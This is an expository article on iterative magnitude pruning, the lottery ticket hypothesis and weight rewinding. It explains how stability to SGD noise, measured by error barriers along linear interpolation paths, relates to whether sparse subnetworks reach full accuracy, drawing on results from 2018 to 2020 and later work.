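# Iterative Magnitude Pruning, Weight Rewinding and Stability to SGD Noise

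## Pruning, winning tickets and rewinding: how the question arose, 2018 to 2019

Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) is a procedure for finding a small part of a neural network that can learn a task on its own about as well as the whole network. It trains the network, removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes, resets the remaining weights to earlier values, and repeats these steps. In small networks, IMP can reset the remaining weights to their random starting values. In larger networks this usually fails, and IMP works only if it resets them to values from a short way into the full network's training. Researchers discovered this in 2018 and 2019 and have since been trying to explain why that short period of training makes such a difference.

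### Training, masks and pruning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts them in small steps. At each step, it computes which way each weight should move to reduce the error on a batch of training examples, then moves the weight a little in that direction. The learning rate controls the size of these moves. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, and a full training run may last a hundred epochs or more.

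SGD trains on the examples in random order, and for image tasks the training code usually also crops or flips the pictures at random, which is called data augmentation. SGD noise is the randomness from both sources. Because of it, two runs that start from identical weights train on different batches and finish with different weights. It is separate from the randomness of the starting weights, since an experimenter can fix those and vary only the noise.

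Pruning a network means setting some of its weights permanently to zero. A mask *m* is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, that records which weights are removed and which are kept. Multiplying the weights *W* by the mask entry by entry, written *m* ⊙ *W*, gives a subnetwork in which only the kept weights affect the output and receive updates. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values after training. Although this rule is crude, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, found that it did about as well as two far more elaborate methods, or better, in more than 4,000 experiments on a translation network and an image classifier.

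IMP removes individual weights regardless of their position in the network. Ordinary hardware gains little speed from such scattered zeros, so the method is interesting mostly for what it reveals about training.

### The procedure

With a number of steps *k* chosen in advance, IMP runs as follows.

1. Draw random starting weights *W*₀.
2. Train the full network for *k* steps and store its weights *W*ₖ. This state is the rewind point. In the original method *k* is 0, so the rewind point is simply *W*₀.
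3. Train on to the end of the schedule.
4. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that have the smallest magnitudes, and update the mask.
5. Put the kept weights back to their values in *W*ₖ, and repeat from step 3 until the network is sparse enough.

Each round prunes 20% of the remaining weights, so the network shrinks geometrically. One round leaves 80% of the weights, two leave 64%, and eight leave 0.8⁸ = 16.8%, a sparsity of 83.2%. Seventeen rounds leave a little over 2%. The recipe has hardly changed since, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the same typical rate and formula.

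Every round of iterative pruning requires another training run. One-shot pruning, which removes all the unwanted weights after a single run, takes much less compute, but Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that iterative pruning reaches smaller subnetworks that still train well. They also tried letting the weights continue training from round to round and resetting them only at the end, but resetting after every round preserved accuracy down to smaller sizes.

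A pruned network needs retraining, commonly done in one of three ways. Fine-tuning keeps the trained values of the surviving weights and trains them further at a low learning rate, usually briefly. Weight rewinding, the method in the list above, resets the surviving weights to their values at step *k* and repeats the training from there. It is called late rewinding when *k* is greater than 0. Learning-rate rewinding, which later work tested as an alternative, keeps the trained values but restarts the learning-rate schedule.

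A subnetwork is matching if it trains to within a stated margin of the full network's accuracy. A winning ticket is a matching subnetwork that starts from the original random weights *W*₀.

### Why sparsity alone proves little

A subnetwork with a fifth of the weights might train to full accuracy because its starting values were unusually good, because the mask picked out the right connections, or because any network of that size would reach the same accuracy. Two controls separate these explanations. Random reinitialization keeps the mask but draws new starting weights, which tests whether the original values matter. Random pruning removes the same number of weights, normally in the same proportion from each layer, but chooses them at random, which tests whether the mask matters.

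In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) pruned 80% of VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The subnetwork reached 93.74% accuracy when trained from its original weights, against 93.76% for the full network. It reached 93.72% when trained from new random weights, so its original weights were not special. The network still had capacity to spare at 80% sparsity. Without the random-weight control, the subnetwork would have looked like a winning ticket. *One ticket to win them all* (2019) accordingly calls a subnetwork a good winning ticket only if it clearly beats random tickets.

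Frankle and Carbin compared the two controls and found that an IMP mask with new weights did better than a random mask on a small fully connected network. On all their convolutional networks (the usual kind for images, in which small filters slide across the picture), the difference was negligible, so the IMP mask gave almost no advantage there without its own starting weights.

### Winning tickets in small networks

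By 2018 researchers knew that they could often remove 90% of a trained network's weights without reducing its accuracy, so a much smaller network could represent what the large one had learned. But they commonly believed that such a small network could not be trained from the start. Frankle and Carbin began this line of work by making one change to an existing pruning procedure. After pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their random values from before training. Their lottery ticket hypothesis states that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original values, can match the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. The name reflects the idea that a large network contains a vast number of overlapping subnetworks, so there are many chances that one of them started with lucky values.

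Their smallest case was XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units can represent XOR perfectly, but only 17.6% of 1,000 such networks with random starting weights learned it perfectly. With ten hidden units, about 93% did. They then removed whole units from the ten-unit networks until two remained, and reset the remaining units to their starting weights. Of the ten-unit networks that had learned XOR perfectly, 84.9% yielded a two-unit network that also did.

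The same pattern appeared on Lenet, a network of 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Subnetworks 91% smaller than the original learned 39% faster on average, and even at 98% sparsity they matched the full network's learning speed and accuracy. On three small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, pruning raised accuracy on held-out images by 3.3 percentage points for Conv-2 with 3% of weights remaining, 3.7 points for Conv-4 with 5.4%, and 2.4 points for Conv-6 with 9.3%. Randomly reinitializing the subnetworks removed the advantage. The full networks were probably overfitting, as Frankle and Carbin suggest, which would make them fairly easy to outperform.

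It was less clear why the starting values were good. In Lenet, weights that ended up in a winning ticket moved further during training than the rest, which suggests that the reason was not that they started close to their trained values. Their exact values also did not matter much. Adding random noise half as large as the spread of the initial weights barely changed the result, and with noise three times that spread the subnetworks still beat random reinitialization. But the choice of which weights to keep did depend on training. Pruning the smallest weights before any training gave a worse result than using an IMP mask with new random weights.

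### Deeper networks

At the standard learning rate of 0.1, IMP found no winning tickets in two deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was VGG-19, with 20 million weights. The other had 20 layers but only 271,000 weights; Frankle and Carbin call it ResNet-18, and later papers call it ResNet-20. At this rate, the VGG-19 subnetworks did no better than the same subnetworks with new random weights.

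Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 restored the familiar pattern, but the best subnetworks of ResNet-18 then reached only 89.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full network at the standard rate. Another remedy was warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training. With 10,000 steps of warmup, VGG-19 had winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of its weights remaining. ResNet-18 needed warmup over 20,000 of its 30,000 training steps and a peak rate of 0.03. No warmup that Frankle and Carbin tried was enough at a rate of 0.1. They could not explain why warmup was necessary and left the question to future work.

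Liu and colleagues compared the original weights with new random ones on CIFAR-10 at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, and the original weights helped only at the lower rate. For ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights pruned in one shot, the original weights reached 90.92% accuracy at 0.01, against 89.71% for random ones. At 0.1 the accuracies were 91.83% and 91.69%, a gap within the variation between runs. The supposed winning ticket trained at 0.01 was therefore less accurate than a randomly initialized subnetwork trained at the usual rate of 0.1. Their explanation was that a low learning rate keeps the final weights near the initial ones, so the initialization still affects the result.

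Frankle and Carbin replied in the final version of their paper. They agreed that VGG-19 tolerates reinitialization up to about 80% sparsity, but found that the original weights made a large difference at higher sparsities, up to 98.5%. This answer is fair, but it rests on runs with warmup. On the standard schedule, the two groups did not really disagree, because neither found winning tickets.

Results on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, were no more encouraging. Liu and colleagues retrained pruned networks on it from new random weights, though they did not test the original ones. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed kept 76.09% accuracy after fine-tuning, almost the full network's 76.15%. From random weights, it reached 74.91% even with a longer schedule, so training from scratch did not find a sparse solution as good as the one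 fine-tuning had shown to exist.

Gale and colleagues then ran the lottery ticket experiment on ResNet-50 with ImageNet and on a Transformer for English-to-German translation, at sparsities from 50% to 98%. They gave each subnetwork its original starting weights and trained it several times. They could not reproduce the effect, and they blamed the size of the models and the difficulty of the tasks. Their test was not a strict replication, because they produced their masks by gradual pruning within a single run, during which removed weights could return, rather than by repeated rounds of IMP. They also judged the subnetworks against the pruned model that had supplied the mask. Within weeks, proper IMP turned out to fail in these settings too, although these differences had left room to hope that it would succeed.

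### Resetting to an early step

The remedy came from a guess about why warmup helps. Warmup lowers the learning rate only near the start of training, so perhaps a high rate harms a sparse network only then, while the network is especially sensitive to noise. If so, the full network could be trained through that early phase and the subnetwork started afterwards. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, which first circulated in March 2019 under a different title, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) did this by resetting the kept weights to their values at an early step instead of step 0. They called this late resetting at first and rewinding soon after.

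The delay could be short. At the standard learning rate, with no warmup, rewinding ResNet-18 to step 500 produced subnetworks that beat the full network. For VGG-19, rewinding to step 100, less than 0.1% of the way through training, was enough.

In Frankle and colleagues' setup, the full ResNet-50 reached 76.14% accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of the subnetworks they pruned in one shot, averaged over three trials.

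| Starting weights of the subnetwork | 70% of weights remaining | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights | 75.55 | 74.79 | 73.43 | 72.31 | 69.32 |
| Original weights (step 0) | 75.52 | 74.78 | 73.62 | 72.24 | 69.43 |
| Weights from epoch 2 | 75.84 | 75.52 | 74.69 | 73.81 | 71.20 |
| Weights from epoch 4 | 76.25 | 76.14 | 75.96 | 75.35 | 73.18 |
| Weights from epoch 10 | 76.25 | 76.16 | 75.93 | 75.54 | 73.66 |

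The top two rows show that the original weights performed no better than new random ones at any sparsity. Rewinding to the weights from after two epochs of training recovers part of the lost performance, and rewinding to four epochs recovers most of it. Rewinding to later points adds little. The standard recipe for this network already includes five epochs of warmup, so ordinary warmup was not enough to prevent the failure here.

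Repeated rounds of pruning produced even smaller subnetworks. Rewinding to epoch 6 of 90 and removing 20% of the remaining weights per round left 21% of the weights after seven rounds, with 76.1% accuracy. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the full network's down to 11% of the weights. Since a single run took nearly a day, the researchers saved time by pruning at epoch 45 instead of at the end. Their other tests suggest that this shortcut lowers accuracy somewhat, so the figures probably understate the method's performance. Without rewinding, repeated pruning barely beat random reinitialization, so the way Gale and colleagues made their masks was not the only reason they failed. A revised version of the paper added two more ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 and SqueezeNet. Inception-v3 lost 70% of its weights and SqueezeNet 50% with no drop in accuracy, after rewinding to points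 3.5% and 6.6% of the way through training, respectively.

Other researchers adopted late resetting immediately. *One ticket to win them all* reports independent confirmation that it matters. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) used it by default in experiments on language processing and reinforcement learning, treating the original method as the special case of resetting to step 0.

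A subnetwork rewound to step 500 is not a winning ticket, because its starting weights are no longer random; they have already been trained as part of the full network. Frankle and colleagues therefore restated the hypothesis. Under the new version, if the full network reaches accuracy *a*\* in *T*\* steps, there is an early step *k*, much smaller than *T*\*, and a mask *m* that keeps few weights, such that *m* ⊙ *W*ₖ trains to at least *a*\* in at most *T*\* − *k* further steps. This gives up the claim, at least for large networks, that such a subnetwork exists at initialization. Nobody seems to have re-established that claim with IMP alone. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) still describes the method as failing on deeper models unless it rewinds to slightly after initialization.

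### A first measure of stability

To test the guess about noise, Frankle and colleagues needed to measure how easily a disturbance changes where a subnetwork ends up after training. In the March version of the paper, they measured stability to pruning. They trained the full network from *W*ₖ and the subnetwork from *m* ⊙ *W*ₖ, then compared the final values of the weights the two share, using the L2 distance between them and the angle between the directions in which they had moved. A short distance means that the remaining weights end up at roughly the values they would have reached without pruning. As a control, they shuffled the mask within each layer. On ResNet-50 with *k* = 0, the IMP subnetwork ended up as far from the full network as the shuffled one did. As the rewind point moved later, the IMP subnetwork ended up closer, up to about epoch 4, where accuracy also levelled off. The shuffled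 subnetwork stayed as far away as before.

The revised version added stability to data order, which directly concerns SGD noise. It is measured as the distance between the results of training the same subnetwork twice from the same weights with different data orders. For Lenet, which has winning tickets, the distance was 20.7 for IMP subnetworks and 58.6 for random ones. ResNet-18 has no winning tickets on its standard schedule, and the distances there were nearly equal, at 66.4 for IMP subnetworks and 66.7 for random ones. With warmup, which makes winning tickets possible, they were 9.5 and 37.4.

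Some of that drop occurs because a lower learning rate moves the weights less, which leaves any two runs closer together. The comparison with random subnetworks on the same schedule is more informative, and there the advantage of IMP went from nothing to a factor of almost four. Late rewinding has a similar side effect, because it leaves fewer steps in which two runs can drift apart. But skipping 500 of 30,000 steps can hardly account for much, and the stability of the IMP subnetworks improved sharply within those 500 steps.

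The evidence was still a correlation, and it relied on the distance between weights, which is a crude measure. Two networks can have very different weights and compute nearly the same function, so a large distance need not mean that the runs have found different solutions. In 2020 the same group replaced this measure with a test of the error along the line between the two trained networks. But the 2019 results had already narrowed the problem to what changes early in training, which for VGG-19 meant the first 100 steps. By step 100, the network has seen about a seventh of its training data once and has more than 99.9% of its training left. A subnetwork with about 2% of its weights can train successfully from that point, but not from step 0.

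## Instability analysis: measuring whether SGD noise changes where training ends

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured the error along the line between two trained networks, a test they named instability analysis. They applied it first to full networks, then to pruned ones.

### The procedure

1. Train a network for *k* steps and store its weights *W*ₖ. If *k* is 0, these are the random starting weights.
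2. Make two copies and train both to the end of the schedule, each with its own SGD noise. Call the results *W*₁ and *W*₂.
3. Build the networks α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂ for values of α between 0 and 1, and measure the error of each.

Each weight in an intermediate network is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two trained networks. At α = 0.5, it is the plain average. The intermediate networks are not trained.

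Write *E*(*W*) for the error of a network with weights *W*, meaning the share of images it classifies wrongly. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends:

*B*(*W*₁, *W*₂) = max over α of *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂)]

Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced values of α. For each *k* they made three comparisons from each of three random initializations and averaged the nine barriers. They counted a network as stable at step *k* if this average was below 2 percentage points.

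Suppose two copies of ResNet-20 finish training with errors of 8.2% and 8.4% on CIFAR-10, a mean of 8.3%. If the worst network on the line between them has an error of 8.9%, the barrier is 0.6 points and the pair counts as stable. If the worst network has an error of 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, the barrier is 81.7 points and the pair is unstable. Testing the two trained networks separately would not distinguish these cases, because their errors are the same in both.

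### An example with two weights

A very small network shows both outcomes. It has one hidden unit and two weights, *a* and *b*, and it multiplies its input first by *a* and then by *b*. If its task is to reproduce the input, any pair with *ab* = 1 is a perfect solution, and a suitable loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

*L*(*a*, *b*) = (*ab* − 1)².

The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, because the two minus signs cancel. Their midpoint, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input and has a loss of 1. The solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) also compute the same function, but their midpoint is (1.5, 0.75), where *ab* = 1.125 and the loss is 0.125², or about 0.016. In both cases the loss along the line is highest at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1 for the first pair and about 0.016 for the second.

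Which solution training reaches depends on the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent changes the weights at each step by

Δ*a* = 0.2 *b*(1 − *ab*) and Δ*b* = 0.2 *a*(1 − *ab*).

Adding the two shows that each step multiplies *a* + *b* by 1 + 0.2(1 − *ab*). This factor is greater than 1 while *ab* is below 1, so *a* + *b* keeps its sign and moves away from zero. Training therefore goes to the (1, 1) side if the sum starts slightly positive and to the (−1, −1) side if it starts slightly negative.

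With noise added, each weight also shifts at random by up to 0.02 per step. At (0.01, 0.01) the gradient moves each weight by only 0.002, so the random shift can be ten times as large, and a single step can push both weights below zero. Two copies that start here can finish with one having positive weights and the other negative, with a barrier of about 1 between them. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient moves each weight by 0.075 towards (1, 1), and the noise is too small to reverse that. Both copies finish with positive weights, and the barrier between them is small unless they finish far apart along the curve *ab* = 1.

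The changeover comes at about (0.1, 0.1), where the gradient step is also about 0.02. The loss there is 0.98, compared with 1 at the origin, so training has removed only 2% of the loss by the time noise can no longer change the side.

This example shows that the low-loss region where training ends can be determined long before the network performs well. It does not explain how real networks behave, because they have millions of weights and their noise depends on the data.

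### When full networks become stable

At *k* = 0, only Lenet was stable, with error rising by less than a percentage point along the line. For the other four networks Frankle and colleagues tested, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. Training on the images in a different order and with different crops can therefore be enough to make the average of two ResNet-50 runs' weights useless, even when both runs start from identical weights and reach the same accuracy.

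The barrier shrank as *k* increased, and every network became stable in the first fifth of training or so.

| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training done | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | Handwritten digits | Step 0 | 0% | Untrained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | About 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | About 20% | 6.3% |
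| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | About 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | About 33% | 22% |

For ResNet-20, 2,000 steps is about five passes through the training images, and it is later than step 500, the rewind point that had worked for the same network in 2019. The gap is wider for ResNet-50, where rewinding to epoch 4 or 6 had been enough but the full network becomes stable only at epoch 18. Rewinding can therefore work from a point before the full network is stable. If stability explains why rewinding works, it must be the stability of the subnetwork, which has to be measured separately.

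As with the distances measured in 2019, the barrier might shrink at larger *k* only because later copies have less time to drift apart. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the analysis of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 but trained every copy for the full number of steps, restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. A copy made at step 2,000 trained for another 63,000 steps instead of 61,000. The barriers were indistinguishable from the original ones, so they shrank because of the network's state at step *k*, not the shorter training time.

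This control was likely to succeed on CIFAR-10, where the networks become stable so early that the copies lose hardly any training time. ImageNet would have been a harder test because a stable copy of ResNet-50 misses a fifth of the schedule, but the control covered only the two smaller networks.

### How much training is left

The errors in the table mostly rule out the possibility that networks become stable only because they have almost finished learning. When they become stable, ResNet-20 still makes three times as many mistakes as at the end of training, and ResNet-50 misclassifies more than half of its test images. Inception-v3 is the closest to its final performance, but still has 11 points to gain.

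When the two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, become stable to SGD noise, their weights are still closer to their random starting values than to their final ones. The ImageNet networks' weights are already closer to their final values at that point, and they approach them slowly from then on.

Two copies of a network that separate at the point of stability can finish training far apart. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between them is more than half the distance a network covers during training. It is about half for Inception-v3 and about a quarter for ResNet-50. All the networks on the line between two such copies perform about as well as the copies themselves. SGD noise therefore still has a large effect on a stable network's final weights, but the weights stay within a wide region of good solutions.

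Frankle and colleagues also measured the barrier between the two copies at every epoch, not only at the end of training. Copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 made after step 2,000 generally had no barrier at any epoch, so they did not separate and come back together. For copies made at step 0, the barrier rose quickly as the networks learned. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because the error on the line between two networks hardly exceeds that of random guessing, and networks that have learned little are already close to that level. A low barrier is therefore informative only if both networks are accurate.

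### Straight lines and curves

The different endpoints that an unstable network can reach in training need not lie in separate valleys of the loss surface. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues had already shown this in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018). They trained pairs of networks from different random initializations and joined each pair by a path made of two straight segments. The two trained networks were the fixed ends of the path, and the bend was a third, adjustable set of weights. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path, computed the loss there, and moved the bend to lower that loss.

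Test error reached 90% on the direct line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It reached 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a Wide ResNet, which has fewer layers but more units in each. On the path with one bend, the error stayed almost constant. Such paths are not unique. Two paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 units apart, although the networks were only 50 units apart.

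Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found the same thing by a different method. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, lowered the loss of each while keeping them spread out, and added more wherever the loss between neighbors was still high. The training loss along the final chain was essentially as low as at its ends, though the test error rose slightly. The networks at the ends computed different functions, since for the deeper architectures at most 70% of the images that two networks got wrong were the same.

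In the two-weight example, a curve can join two solutions at zero loss even when the straight line between them can't. The solutions (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both lie on the curve *ab* = 1, where the loss is zero everywhere, but the midpoint of the straight line between them has a loss of 0.32. No curve can join (1, 1) to (−1, −1) at zero loss, because it would have to cross *a* = 0, where the loss is 1.

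A second hidden unit removes that obstacle. If its weights are *c* and *d*, the network multiplies its input by *ab* + *cd*. The path starts at *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = *d* = 0. First, *a* and *b* fall to 0 while *c* and *d* rise to 1. Then *a* and *b* fall to −1 while *c* and *d* return to 0. The loss stays at zero if the weights change at rates that keep *ab* + *cd* equal to 1. The straight line between the same two solutions still passes through the point where all four weights are zero, so its barrier is still 1. The existence of a zero-loss curve after adding a unit agrees with an earlier result that Draxler and colleagues describe, in which a network with three hidden units had high barriers between its solutions and larger versions did not.

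Frankle and colleagues expected curves of this kind to connect all the networks they trained, stable or not. If so, a test that allowed curves would give the same result at step 0 as at step 2,000, so a stricter test that requires a straight line is more useful. They knew of only one case before 2020 in which a straight line had connected trained networks, a 2019 experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter with small networks that started from the same weights and trained on separate parts of a set of handwritten digits. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connections usually appear only between networks that shared their early training, or after permutation alignment.

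A flat line also means that the weights of the two networks can be averaged without hurting performance. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Butterfly Effect* that a zero barrier is necessary for a convex, or bowl-shaped, region but does not establish one without further assumptions. When papers say that an unstable network reaches different minima, the safest reading is that its training runs end at points with a barrier on the straight line between them.

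### Choices that affect the barrier

Frankle and colleagues chose the 2% threshold by judgement, to allow for random variation and because the error rises by similar amounts along the curved paths found in 2018. But two percentage points would add about a third to the final error of VGG-16 and only a twelfth to that of ResNet-50. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) used a similar cut-off in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, but argued that an absolute barrier does not account for the difficulty of the task. To compare datasets, they divided the barrier by the mean test accuracy of the two networks.

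Averaging over nine pairs can also hide an unstable pair. If eight pairs have no barrier and one has a barrier of 17 points, the mean is 1.9, which would count as stable. The standard deviations in the 2020 plots would show such a case, but the single step at which a network "becomes stable" would not.

Since the barrier falls gradually as *k* increases, a stricter threshold would give later steps. Kwok and colleagues treated stability as a matter of degree by changing the weights of one copy once, by a controlled amount, and then training both copies with identical SGD noise. On ResNet-20, the size of the change needed to create a barrier grew throughout training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still had an effect. Step 2,000 is therefore best understood as the point at which ResNet-20 can withstand the noise its particular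 training recipe produces.

The measured barrier can also depend on whether error is computed on training or test images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the training and test barriers were almost identical. On ImageNet, the training barrier was slightly higher at every *k*, so by that measure ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point Frankle and colleagues examined. They used test error for the rest of the paper for simplicity. But SGD uses only the training images, so the training barrier is arguably the better guide to where optimization is heading. For Inception-v3, the claim that the outcome is settled 16% of the way through training holds only for test error.

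Later papers changed the formula in small ways. Kwok and colleagues measured training loss instead of error, and they subtracted a straight line between the two networks' losses instead of the mean of those losses. If two networks have errors of 6% and 10%, and the error rises evenly between them, the 2020 formula gives a barrier of 2 percentage points, because the highest error on the path is the weaker network's own 10% and the mean is 8%. The sloping baseline gives zero. The difference is negligible if the two networks are about equally accurate.

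The number of points on the line probably matters even less. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) used 11 and found them sufficient. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues note in *BUMP* (2026) that the peak is usually near the midpoint, where it can be found even with a coarse grid.

Batch normalization is a more serious complication. Every network in the table except Lenet uses it. It rescales the signals inside a network, and at test time it uses means and variances stored during training. An averaged network produces different internal signals, so the stored values may no longer fit, and its error can rise for that reason alone. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* therefore recalculates them for each intermediate network with a pass through the whole training set. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes the same kind of mismatch as a reason barriers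 can stay high even between well-aligned networks. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?*, found that the stored statistics also strongly influenced the shape of the error curve between a network's starting weights and its trained weights. Barriers from different papers are comparable only if the papers handled these statistics in the same way.

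### What a flat line can hide

Two points with equal loss can differ in how steeply the loss rises around them. In the two-weight example, the curvature across the curve of solutions *ab* = 1 is 2(*a*² + *b*²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, 0.5). Noise knocks the weights off the curve, and the gradient pushes them back. The weights have less room to move where the loss rises more steeply, so over many steps they tend to drift towards the flatter region near (1, 1), even though the loss is zero everywhere on the curve.

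Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found this effect in real networks. They built curved low-loss paths between trained Wide ResNets, and the curvature rose sharply away from the ends even where the loss was flat. They placed a network partway along such a path and trained it with SGD, putting it back on the path every few steps. It moved back to the nearer end, even though the loss there was slightly higher. Smaller batches and higher learning rates, which both increase the noise, made it move back faster.

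They also repeated the 2020 procedure on ResNet-20. The loss barrier disappeared once the copies separated late enough in training, but a bump in the curvature remained even between copies that separated somewhat later. A 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, behaved the same way. The comparison is rough because it sets the relative change in loss against the relative change in curvature, which are different quantities. But it casts doubt on whether a stable network can move freely through the whole region that counts as one by the error barrier. SGD noise may still confine each copy to its own part of that region.

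Stable copies do not make the same predictions either. Frankle and colleagues compared their full networks on the digits and CIFAR-10 in four other ways: the L2 distance between the weights, the angle between them, the number of images the two copies classified differently, and the difference between their losses on each image. The L2 distance fell linearly with the logarithm of *k*, with no visible change when the networks became stable. The angle behaved similarly. The number of images classified differently hardly depended on *k*, except for a gradual decline at the latest steps for versions of ResNet-20 trained with a lower learning rate or warmup. The differences in loss followed the same pattern.

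Two stable copies of a full network thus disagree on roughly as many images as two unstable copies do. In these experiments, the change at step 1,000 or 2,000 appeared only in the error along the line between the two copies' weights. In IMP subnetworks, by contrast, the distances and disagreements between copies fell along with the barriers.

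## The 2020 finding: very sparse subnetworks reach full accuracy only when stable

Frankle and colleagues then ran instability analysis on pruned networks. They applied a mask to the full network's weights from step *k*, trained two copies of the resulting subnetwork with different SGD noise, and measured the copies' accuracy and the error barrier between them. At the highest sparsities where IMP works, its subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable to SGD noise.

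### How they chose the sparsities

Frankle and colleagues call a sparsity trivial if even randomly pruned subnetworks match the full network's accuracy at that sparsity. To find subnetworks well beyond the trivial sparsities, they ran IMP on each network at many sparsities and with many rewind points. They then picked the highest sparsity at which at least one rewind point gave a subnetwork within about one standard deviation of the full network's accuracy.

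The resulting levels vary widely. VGG-16 keeps 1.5% of its weights, or about 220,000 out of 14.7 million. ResNet-20 starts with only 274,000 weights and keeps 16.8% of them. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the two ImageNet networks, keep 30%. Frankle and colleagues pruned these two in one shot to save compute. Repeated rounds of pruning had already taken ResNet-50 down to 21% in 2019, so 30% is not its limit.

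Choosing this way guarantees that every network has some rewind point from which its subnetwork matches, but not that the subnetwork is stable from that point or unstable from earlier ones. Matching and stability therefore might not have coincided.

### Subnetworks with their original weights

The table gives the results for *k* = 0, with accuracies in percent, averaged over three initializations. The low-rate variants use a learning rate of 0.01 instead of the standard 0.1. The warmup variants raise the rate to 0.03 for ResNet-20 and 0.1 for VGG-16 over the first 30,000 of 63,000 steps.

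| Network | Weights remaining | Full network | IMP subnetwork | Accuracy lost (points) | Random pruning | Random reinitialization | IMP subnetwork stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 0.1 | 96.7 | 97.5 | Yes |
| ResNet-20, standard | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 3.2 | 88.6 | 88.8 | No |
| ResNet-20, low rate | 8.6% | 88.8 | 89.0 | −0.2 | 85.7 | 84.7 | Yes |
| ResNet-20, warmup | 8.6% | 89.7 | 89.6 | 0.1 | 85.7 | 85.6 | Yes |
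| VGG-16, standard | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 2.8 | 89.4 | 91.0 | No |
| VGG-16, low rate | 5.5% | 91.7 | 91.6 | 0.1 | 90.1 | 90.2 | Yes |
| VGG-16, warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 0.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | 76.1 | 73.7 | 2.4 | 73.1 | 73.4 | No |
| Inception-v3 | 30% | 78.1 | 75.7 | 2.4 | 75.2 | 75.5 | No |

All five stable subnetworks come within 0.2 points of the full network, and all four unstable ones fall at least 2.4 points short.

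The cleanest comparison is VGG-16, whose standard and warmup versions have the same architecture, sparsity and peak learning rate, and differ only in how the rate reaches that peak. Warmup makes the subnetwork stable and reduces its accuracy gap to the full network from 2.8 points to 0.2. Warmup also makes the full network easier to match by lowering its accuracy, but only by 0.3 points. This effect is larger for ResNet-20, whose full network loses 2 to 3 points when trained with warmup or at the low rate. Even so, the low-rate subnetwork reaches 89.0% accuracy with half as many weights as the standard subnetwork, which reaches 88.5%.

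Frankle and Carbin chose the low learning rates and warmup in 2018 because these settings made IMP work, before anyone had measured the error barrier between pruned networks. The same settings turned out to make the subnetworks stable, which is better evidence of a link between stability and accuracy than if they had been chosen for stability. A low learning rate alone does not explain this stability. Randomly pruned and reinitialized versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained at the same low rates, but the error when interpolating between their trained copies still rose almost to the level of random guessing.

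Frankle and colleagues describe the IMP subnetworks in the four failed cases as no more accurate than either control. This is true for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, IMP beats the controls by 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is small compared with the 2.4 points it loses. For VGG-16, however, the IMP mask beats a random mask by 1.5 points, and new random weights do as well under the IMP mask as the original weights. The mask therefore seems to have helped somewhat for VGG-16, even though the starting weights did not.

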